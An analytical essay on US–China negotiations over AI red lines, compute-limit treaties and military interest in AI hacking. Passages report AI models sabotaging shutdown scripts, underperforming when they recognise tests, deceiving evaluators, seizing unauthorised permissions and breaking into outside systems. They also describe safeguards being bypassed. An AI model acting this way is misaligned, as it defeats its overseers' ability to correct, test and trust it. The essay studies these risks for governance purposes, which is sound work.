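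Middle powers have one form of leverage over AI that they never had over mines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. In principle, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could refuse to supply any country that ignored the red lines. The IDAIS scientists' condition on market access would work similarly. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on the United States for their security, so it is hard to imagine either cutting off American supplies to enforce a red line on hacking. Without such pressure, a cyber norm could shape what smaller countries allow and give American and Chinese critics something to cite, but it would not halt AI training in the United States or China.

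### Whether scientists should do the trimming

The remaining argument is that scientists should leave the cuts to governments, because scientists are better placed to judge what is dangerous than what governments will concede. If scientists remove cyberattack before talks begin, Washington and Beijing get an exclusion they might otherwise have had to bargain for. Communications of the ACM reports a similar view from Aguirre, a speaker who supports red lines and says scientists should share what they know with politicians, who should work towards agreement on the boundaries.

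Dropping an item may also look like permission. In *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, host Jacob Haimes worried that any red line implicitly accepts whatever falls short of it. Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society, replied that red lines don't excuse lesser harms, and that without them people would have nothing to point to. Her answer is reasonable for a line that exists, but less reassuring about one that scientists published in 2024 and then withdrew, since governments could conclude that the scientists no longer minded.

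Scientists could also guess wrong about what governments will reject. China told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the world should prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, in a statement quoted by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Global Call's lead organisers. That statement is much weaker than a treaty commitment, but someone removing items they expected Beijing to reject might well have started with autonomous weapons.

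The scientists in Beijing seem to have worked in the order this argument recommends. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that they agreed on the five red lines before they met Chinese officials, but it does not explain how they chose the five or whether they considered what governments would accept. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes one participant, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, as reporting "remarkable agreement" on the lines.

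In *International AI safety dialogues*, published less than five months earlier, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend that participants in US–Chinese dialogues look for the truth together instead of negotiating. Heide also signed the first IDAIS statement. The three also suggest avoiding military applications, because talk of national security encourages people to think that one side must lose. If the Beijing organisers followed this advice, it could explain why the list omits autonomous weapons. Cyberattack may have stayed because the scientists saw it as something an AI might do by itself, rather than as a tool of espionage. That is a guess, as the advice does not cover the Beijing meeting.

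Stuart Russell, who also signed the first IDAIS statement, and other AI specialists were more explicit about their standards in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They wanted a line to be clear, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. They did not require that governments be willing to agree to it. Their examples include a flat ban on AI breaking into computer systems without authorisation. For physical attacks on people, they allow a possible exception for regulated military uses, so they did consider what armies might want, but they made no such exception for government hackers. They do not recommend that regulators adopt any of these lines.

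The Global Call's organisers paid much more attention to what others would accept. Their FAQ describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Segerie thought that putting a specific line into the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", partly because the team could not agree on wording and considered some versions harmful. One organiser explained in a discussion of *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* that they also left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted. But they were seeking prominent signatories, not the agreement of the US and Chinese governments, which would have to stop training. The examples of red lines they gave separately still included cyberattack.

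By November 2025, some of them were asking the question behind the mutual-fear test. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from Segerie's organisation, the French Center for AI Safety, proposes studying which capabilities rival states "themselves fear or consider destabilizing". It lists this as future work, so the campaign had not chosen its examples by such a test. Cizem already had a rough answer. She thinks military lines are especially hard, because a country that limits its own use of AI reveals that limit to its adversaries, and that several other lines are more achievable.

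However, a scientist's list can lose influence if governments keep ignoring it. Officials who dismiss the cyber line as naive may also take the line on self-copying less seriously. The French agenda raises a related concern about false alarms. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and the agenda argues that trying to ban models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, whom The Future Society had asked to consider political feasibility, warned that red lines could become purely symbolic for lack of technical verification, but they still kept cyberattack on their list.

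There is little evidence that making the list ambitious discredits it. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, lost credibility in Washington, but Guest and colleagues attribute this to a funder whom Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in making policy. His remark appears in the organisers' own *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, so it deserves some caution, and governments can use a statement without accepting its line on hacking. But the Beijing statement does not oblige governments to adopt all five lines or none. Diplomats could adopt the line on self-copying and leave the one on cyberattack for later, without the scientists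 having to withdraw it.

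## The case for rewording the lines around human control and non-state users

Negotiators can reword a line instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. A government that wants a hacking model for its own spies doesn't want criminals to have one, or the model to start attacking people unprompted. The line could therefore cover use by non-state groups, or attacks that no human authorised, without restricting the government's own use.

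In the formula for the mutual-fear test, a reworded line would remove h, the harm from accidents and non-state actors, but not r, the harm from the rival's use. Each government would keep v, the value of holding the capability. With the invented numbers for network break-in, a reworded line that worked perfectly would move each government from −3 in an open race to −1, compared with zero under a full halt. Each would get two-thirds of the benefit of a full halt while giving up almost no military capability, though that share depends entirely on the numbers chosen. Each side would still rely on the other to comply, since criminals could attack Americans with a model they had stolen in China.

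### What the Beijing wording covers

The cyber line in the Beijing statement from IDAIS applies to any AI system "able to autonomously execute" seriously damaging cyberattacks. Because of the words "able to", a model is over the line once it has the skill, even if an intelligence agency keeps it on a locked server and it never attacks anyone. "Autonomously" doesn't exempt the agency either, because it describes how the model carries out an attack, not who ordered it. Even if an officer chose the target and signed the order, the model would be over the line if it could do the rest alone.

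This leaves government hackers some room to use AI, because a model that finds flaws or writes code while a person directs each step is not executing an attack autonomously. The signatories may also have meant only attacks that no human had asked for. But then "able to" is hard to interpret, because a model that can attack on command also has the skill to attack without being asked.

The line on replication already contains the kind of exception a defence ministry would want. It forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Similar wording in the cyber line would let a state keep its own tools, but the statement doesn't explain why that line has no such exception. Perhaps the scientists could imagine good reasons for a laboratory to approve self-improvement, but did not want to appear to endorse cyberattacks that a human had approved.

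The deception line needs much less work, because no government wants a model that misleads its own "designers or regulators". The word "regulators" could still cause trouble, though. If the treaty's inspectors come from abroad, a government might quite like its models to seem weaker than they are, and could train them to underperform whenever a foreigner tests them. The government would be the real deceiver, but the inspection would fail all the same. (This is an inference, as the statement does not discuss foreign inspectors.)

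Removing a red line from the list could also narrow the deception line, which covers only deception about "the preceding red lines". If negotiators delete the cyber line, a model that hides its hacking skill from its developers no longer breaks the deception line. Negotiators would have to rewrite the deception line to cover dangerous abilities in general.

Persuasion of foreign publics is different because governments may want to use it themselves. Several lists already separate it from deception of overseers. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) describes a new threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale, alongside reviews of models that might resist shutdown. Participants at the Athens Roundtable likewise discussed hidden objectives as a loss-of-control risk and mass persuasion as a manipulation risk.

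Persuasion and loss of human control can be listed separately in a treaty, but they are harder to separate in a model. According to The Future Society, participants at the Roundtable worried that a model without access to some resource could persuade a person to provide it. A system that can persuade foreign voters may also be able to persuade the technician who holds the password. It might do so with true arguments, which the line on deception would not cover.

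### Forbidding release instead of ability

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of prohibiting the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Under that wording, an agency could go on building and using such an agent if it kept the agent on its own servers, because it would not have released it.

The organisers then blur the point by listing the minimum that the line should cover: mass phishing for login details with tools that novices can use, autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Only the first item refers to users. A strict reader could take the others as limits on what AI is able to do, which would again cover the state's own tools. The FAQ also classes the example as an AI behaviour, though releasing a model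 is a human action. The World Economic Forum draws the same distinction more clearly by classing limits on human misuse of AI as limits on use.

The table below shows how negotiators might reword each contested line. The wordings are illustrations, not proposals by any government or campaign.

| Line | Illustrative rewording | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No AI system may attack computers without an order from a legally responsible official. No one may let non-state actors obtain a system that can carry out seriously damaging attacks alone. | States could build, keep and use such systems, including against each other. |
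| Deception of overseers | No AI system may consistently mislead the people responsible for it, or inspectors admitted under the treaty, about what it can or will do. | Armed forces could use AI to deceive an enemy. |
| Persuasion | No AI system may try to shift public opinion unless an accountable person has ordered it. No one may give non-state actors a system that persuades better than human experts. | Governments could run influence campaigns at home and abroad. |
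| Battlefield autonomy | No weapon may attack outside the area, period and types of target that a commander has set. No one may supply such weapons to non-state groups. | Weapons could choose individual targets without a human decision each time. |

Requiring only "human authorisation" would not be enough for the cyber line, because a criminal could give it. The draft therefore requires authorisation by a responsible official and has a separate rule on access.

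The rewording barely weakens the line on deception. The cyberattack line would no longer protect against the rival state, but it would still protect against criminals and runaway systems. The persuasion line would lose most of its purpose, because the Global Call's example concerns influence operations aimed at elections, and governments are among the most likely to run them. The Athens participants also objected to "secret loyalty", where a system covertly serves its provider instead of its user, but a government whose companies export AI models might want that. The weapons draft is also far weaker than what the Athens participants wanted, which was human confirmation of each lethal engagement.

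### Signs that the governments think this way

Since the talks resumed, American officials have described the danger as a matter of who uses the models. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned dialogue would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He did not propose that either government give up such models.

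In early September, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer, Washington suggested more specific talks on cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. It also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent such attacks. An anonymous source described these suggestions in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A White House official said that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September, but Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters that the dialogue now existed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that he also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could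 threaten national security.

The September proposal supports the rewording position fairly well, because it would put cyberattack on the agenda and ask companies, not spy agencies, to restrain themselves. But the same source told Reuters that Washington feared a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. That sounds at least partly like fear of the rival's own capability, which the reworded line would not address. Better wording would also not settle the dispute over American controls on advanced chips, which Beijing wanted to reopen at the summit, according to a Nikkei report summarised in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026).

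Chinese scholars have been more explicit about users than their government has. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments begin with cyber and biological misuse, agree on which kinds of infrastructure deserve protection, and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She also proposes joint work against AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and fraud.

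A negative list would resemble a reworded cyber line, since it would name acts instead of skills. It could restrain governments a little by putting hospitals or power grids off limits to everyone. But Xiao wants the list to be voluntary and doesn't connect it to training. Her colleague Sun Chenghao includes terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border risks to assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would focus cooperation on high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These are scholars' opinions, not official policy.

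The official Chinese text that fits best is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 released it on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that models pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, or deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. This is very nearly the danger described in the Beijing statement's deception line.

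The framework's division of the cyber danger also suits the rewording. One entry covers the spread of attack skills to people who can now launch complex attacks by typing plain-language instructions, and another covers agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. A government's own attack tool, used on orders and kept secret, does not fit well under either entry.

MIRI quotes Xi Jinping making similar demands in July, when he called for measures to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". Neither Xi's speech nor the TC260 framework commits China to halting any AI training. TC260 puts promoting AI innovation first among its aims and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

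Keeping models from non-state actors could also disadvantage China more than the United States. Several leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no one can check who uses a downloaded copy. TC260 acknowledges that users may strip out an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already noticed growing official concern about the abuse of open models. Cai, however, warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Beijing could therefore agree that criminal use of AI is dangerous but still reject the rule against giving non-state actors access to the models.

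### Whether these lines could trigger a halt

Suppose a laboratory's new model can take over a power company's network on command. Under the Beijing wording, it has crossed the cyber line, and training would stop if that line were a trigger. Under the reworded version, inspectors would ask whether the model attacks without orders and whether criminals could get hold of it. If the answer to both is no, the laboratory could keep training stronger models, because no level of hacking skill would by itself trigger a halt.

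A halt on training is also poorly suited to stopping misuse by criminals and other non-state users, because it would not take away the models they already have. Governments could address this misuse directly, without halting any training, through rules on releasing models, checking customers and protecting model files from theft. The Global Call's cyber example is a rule of this kind, and the American proposal would rely on similar measures by companies.

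A treaty could combine the two approaches, though no government has proposed one that does. Training would stop when a model became good enough at hacking, and resume once the developer had shown that non-state actors could not obtain the model and that it attacked only on orders. OpenAI's rule on critical cyber skills works roughly like this. Intelligence agencies would still get their tool, but later, and a delay may be the most they would accept. However, a government in a hurry would press for an easy demonstration, and the halt might then last only a few weeks.

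The ban on unauthorised attacks could work as a trigger by itself, because inspectors can test for the behaviour before release. They could give a model a task that it would finish sooner by breaking into a system it has been told to leave alone. But this tests what a model tends to do, which is harder to establish than what it can do. A model that detects the test may behave well until it is over, as in the reports TC260 cites. Under this position, the cyber line therefore depends heavily on the deception line, and rewording the cyber line would achieve very little if negotiators dropped the deception line.

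### Proving who gave the order

A rule about authorisation is much harder to enforce outside the laboratory. The victim of a cyberattack can study what the intruder did, but any record of an order to attack is in the attacker's files. Xiao warns that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate for an accident.

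The reworded line would make this worse by giving a government reasons to lie. If it ordered the attack, the treaty allows what it did, but admitting it invites retaliation. If its model acted alone, admitting that stops its training programme. A government in that position would probably say nothing, or blame criminals. It could also approve the attack after the fact and backdate the order. (These incentives are an inference from the wording, not something that negotiators have reported.)

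Genuine approval may not mean much either. The Athens participants thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a person supervising an AI weapon was deciding or "rubber-stamping" the machine's choices. The same would apply to hacking, where one official could approve a thousand targets in a morning. It is also not always clear who counts as a non-state actor, since governments can hire private hackers or tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners.

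A tamper-proof log of orders would help in principle, but an intelligence agency would never let its rival check a list of its operations. Companies might accept the unalterable records that the Athens participants favoured, which would cover training runs and the limits on each system.

The new incident channel could clear up some of the confusion. Sun told Lim and Kok that contact points and agreed ways of classifying incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the channel needs only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. The precedents are poor, though. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Even if someone answers this time, the caller can only say that the attack was an accident, and the other side would still have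 to decide whether to believe it.

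## The case that no choice of triggers avoids the military cost

The choice and wording of triggers can affect when a halt begins, but not what it stops. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help with protein design. So if a laboratory has to stop training because its latest model can copy itself, the armed forces also lose the next model's other uses, a loss that the mutual-fear formula left out.

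This fourth position is partly an inference. Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, object to AI treaties of every kind and don't discuss triggers. But their point about general-purpose models suggests how a defence ministry might price a halt:

expected military cost = P × T × M

The expected military cost of a halt is the chance that some trigger goes off, multiplied by the number of years the halt then lasts and the military value of a year's progress in AI. Shortening the list of triggers lowers only the chance of a halt. If, for illustration, that chance fell from 90% to 60%, two-thirds of the expected cost would remain. The chance would hardly fall at all if the capabilities left on the list tend to arrive at about the same time as the ones removed.

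A treaty could avoid most of this cost only by stopping something narrower than frontier training, such as whatever makes models better at hacking. That would work only if developers can improve a model's other abilities without also making it better at hacking.

### How closely capabilities rise together

Researchers study this with a method borrowed from intelligence testing. They put scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test run on many models. Then they find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models, called the first principal component. With twelve tests, it would account for about a twelfth of the variation if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if they measured exactly the same thing.

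The true figure is much nearer the top of that range. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found 96 model configurations with results on all twelve of the benchmarks he chose. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.79. The two figures are closely related. If every pair among k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

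[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

which comes to 81% for twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79.

Other studies found somewhat lower but still large shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its data come from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 2024 figure of 65.6% from Ilić and Gignac. In human intelligence tests, the share is usually 40 to 60%.

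These figures make AI capabilities look more closely linked than they are, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores similarly rise together because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. He also found that several factors predicted a missing benchmark score slightly better than one did, although the advantage reversed under some statistical methods. So there is only a little separate structure under the general factor.

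The general factor may have begun to weaken in 2024. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put its share at 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and at 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. But the second figure comes from only four models. Zhu's larger, later sample shows little sign that the decline continued, though he used different benchmarks.

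Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes as far as treating capability as one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and fits them to the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

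A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit is good, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks from different fields agree almost as well (median rank correlation of 0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79). But according to the paper, one number can't fully describe a model that is better than its rival at coding and worse with images.

The high correlations have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. The evidence for the contingent world is a second, smaller component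 in the benchmark scores, which Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths. The top five are all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that did not by itself make its models good at advanced maths.

A halt on all frontier training would stop the same work in either world. For a narrower halt, the difference matters a great deal, because in a contingent world a treaty could in principle forbid the work that produces models capable of hacking and leave the rest alone.

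### What happened when a developer held back on hacking

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests hacking or persuasion. The correlations also reflect only what developers chose to build, so they can't show what would happen if a developer tried to improve one ability while holding back another. Any claim that persuasion rises with other abilities is therefore an extrapolation. Anthropic has come fairly close to testing whether hacking can be held back while other abilities improve.

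Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) describes a cybersecurity index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in that index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because they already did that well.

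*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks and that the jump in its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But the blogger Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic deliberately trained it for hacking. If Beren is right, Mythos is evidence for the contingent world, and a laboratory could have chosen not to build it.

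Anthropic then tried to limit hacking ability in its other models. According to ITPro, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the resulting model had more general ability than its predecessor but roughly the same hacking skill, so the two did not rise together in at least this one release.

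Anthropic again left out specific cyber training for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, but the model was still better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which the company attributed to general gains in capability. In a test on open-source software reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, close to the 80% for the stronger Mythos 5, but it turned them into working attacks in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as close to the company's best in general ability and as the new leader on some tests of coding and office work.

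So models seem to get better at finding flaws as their general ability grows, with almost no extra training, while their ability to exploit those flaws lags unless a developer trains for it. The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, with few successful attacks, but it suggests that a ban on training models to attack computers would slow attacks without stopping general progress. Nobody has proposed such a treaty, and inspectors would need to see what a laboratory trained its models on, not just how many chips it used. A defence ministry might also object that it doesn't want a model like Opus 5, which finds the enemy's weak points but can't use them.

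Developers could instead filter material about hacking out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge after training. Both methods would presumably work better for a narrow body of facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which relies on the same understanding of software that makes a model a good programmer.

Restricting access is easier. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 blocks requests for penetration testing and for code that exploits flaws. A government would like this arrangement because it could keep the full version for itself. But the block only limits who can use the skill, and users may get around it. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, reportedly after Amazon researchers had bypassed their safeguards. They think no current frontier model could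 withstand such attempts.

### Stopping before the dangerous capability appears

If nobody can reliably train the next model without making it a better hacker, governments could drop lists of triggers and limit training itself. Four researchers at MIRI propose this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would reach well below today's frontier. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

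The MIRI team gives two reasons for not waiting until a model shows a dangerous capability. First, nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, so a halt that waits for it may come too late. Second, once such a model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as ban further training, and that takes more intrusive inspection. Both objections apply to any halt triggered by capabilities, however many are on the list of triggers.

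This plan doesn't try to avoid the military cost. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept this because they expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to escape human control and very possibly to cause human extinction. Unlike a list of triggers, the plan wouldn't require any government to admit how well its models hack, a diplomatic advantage that Scher and colleagues don't mention.

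The armed forces could also get more out of the models they already had. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to take over. The models' performance rose steadily, with no plateau, as the testers multiplied the computing power available during the attack. During a training halt, an intelligence agency could therefore pay for more computing power and get part of the improvement that training no longer supplied. The halt would weaken the agency somewhat less than the fourth position implies, and would also protect its targets less.

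A limit on compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run just under the 10^22 monitoring line would match what a 10^24 run achieves today, and no one would have to report it. A single invention can bring faster gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

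The team would therefore ban research on more capable general AI as well, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to do the research. The ban would also raise the military cost, since governments could no longer make up for the limit on chips with better algorithms.

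*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI proposal, would require less of governments at the outset. They would first build an "Off Switch", the monitoring and legal powers needed to halt AI development, and use it later. A government could support this plan without having decided when to halt or which capability should trigger the halt.

### Why sceptics would rather race

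Dodge and Hochberg start from much the same premise, that frontier AI is too general for anyone to separate weapons from useful tools, and conclude that the United States should sign nothing. They expect China to cheat and benefit from it. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. As precedents, they cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and Soviet breaches of Cold War agreements.

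Instead of a treaty, they want Washington to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They consider compute, model files and skilled engineers impossible to inspect or cap, a claim from a section that the two say Claude largely wrote and they edited. The claim fits poorly with their remedy, because a government that can keep chips away from China must have some idea where the chips are. They acknowledge that current controls have serious gaps, and cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. That evidence weakens the case for export controls as well as the case for a compute treaty.

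Neither team names the other, but each has an answer to the other's main point. The MIRI plan assumes bad faith. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they would not rely on voluntary declarations. Each government would use its own intelligence services to look for hidden data centres, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to known ones. Punishment would begin with sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the violator's AI projects. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that the powers of the 1930s could also have acted against Germany but lacked the will.

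Doubts about enforcement are more convincing for research than for chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and specialised equipment, but a few people may be able to develop a better algorithm in secret. If a research ban is unenforceable, the compute limit gradually loses its effect, as the MIRI team's own figures show.

Dodge and Hochberg propose little that would reduce the risk of loss of control. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such models, but keeping chips from China does nothing about an American model that behaves this way. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of both war and loss of control as high under a similar strategy, in which the US government races to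 build advanced AI and dominate its development worldwide.

In September 2026, Scott Bessent objected that the United States can't pause because China won't. That is a narrower claim than a prediction that China would cheat. MIRI agrees with him about a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI and Bessent disagree about whether China would stop if the United States did, and Bessent gave no evidence on that. The Center for American Progress allows for a pessimistic reading of his remark, in which the United States would not pause even if China cooperated.

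Chinese state television has made a similar complaint about Washington. In a post quoted by the think tank, the broadcaster said that if America wants to talk about rules, it must first prove they are "equally effective against its own companies". Each side doubts that the other would restrain its own laboratories, and a shorter list of triggers would not reassure either side.

### How long the armed forces would wait

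A halt of a few weeks would do an army almost no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training on new models in July 2026 after some of their models had broken into outside websites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would keep their limits in place for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Their possible conditions for lifting the limits include a field of safety research with years of proven success, so a general would have to treat the limits as close to permanent.

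Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for something between the two. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a treaty limiting compute, and recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A government that disliked the conditions could therefore expect to be free of the limit after five to seven years, which is much easier to accept than an open-ended halt. However, Finke worries that laboratories would spend the last part of a fixed term getting ready to race.

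He would also let a country leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outside country suddenly began to catch up. Arms control treaties have usually required longer notice. The 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

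Short notice limits what a government risks by signing, but it also makes the other side's promise less valuable. Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. If American laboratories stood still, a Chinese laboratory that trained in secret for roughly that long would draw level, so inspectors would have to catch it well before then. (This is an inference from his figure, and it assumes that the Chinese laboratory kept up its usual pace.)

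None of the eight sets of agreements that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. An AI treaty needs such conditions because a compute limit is only a stand-in for danger and stops harmless models along with harmful ones. A ban on AI systems with particular capabilities, such as copying themselves or carrying out serious cyberattacks, could in principle do without them because it would forbid only the dangerous systems. Finke still prefers compute limits because nobody has yet defined those capabilities in a way that developers could not game, and governments may disagree about which ones are too valuable to restrict. A capability ban would spare the armed forces only if laboratories could build the next model without the forbidden skill. With Opus 5, Anthropic managed that for exploiting security flaws but not for finding them.

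## How much both states want AI for cyber operations

A government that wants AI most for exploiting security flaws would lose a lot from a halt, even one that covered only the models good at it. The mutual-fear arithmetic used invented values, and the real ones are secret. But governments reveal something about them through what they buy, whom they hack and how they react when a company brings them a dangerous discovery.

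The United States publishes some of its cyber budgets but keeps most of its operations secret. China keeps both secret, so most of what outsiders know about its hacking comes from the governments and companies that say it hacked them.

### What AI adds to hacking

Good hackers and the unknown software flaws they rely on are both scarce, but AI makes the flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations searching their own software with Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months. They were looking for flaws to fix, but an attacker could use the same list. Checking and repairing the flaws is now the slow part, and attackers don't need to repair them.

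AI also lets an agency attack more targets at once and move faster inside each network. A human team can work on only a few networks at a time, while an agency can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for. The agency also needs fewer experts, which matters to governments that lose their best hackers to better-paid private jobs. A model can be worth having without beating the best hackers, as long as it lets an average recruit do much of what they do.

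### What Washington is buying

US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, asked for $5 million for a new AI project in its fiscal 2026 budget, out of $1.3 billion for research and development, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. Its next request was for $138 million. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) lists offensive cyber among the activities the money is meant to measurably improve. The 2,660 percent increase is mostly due to the small starting amount, and some of the money would go to defence. Still, $138 million is about a tenth of the command's research and development budget from the year before.

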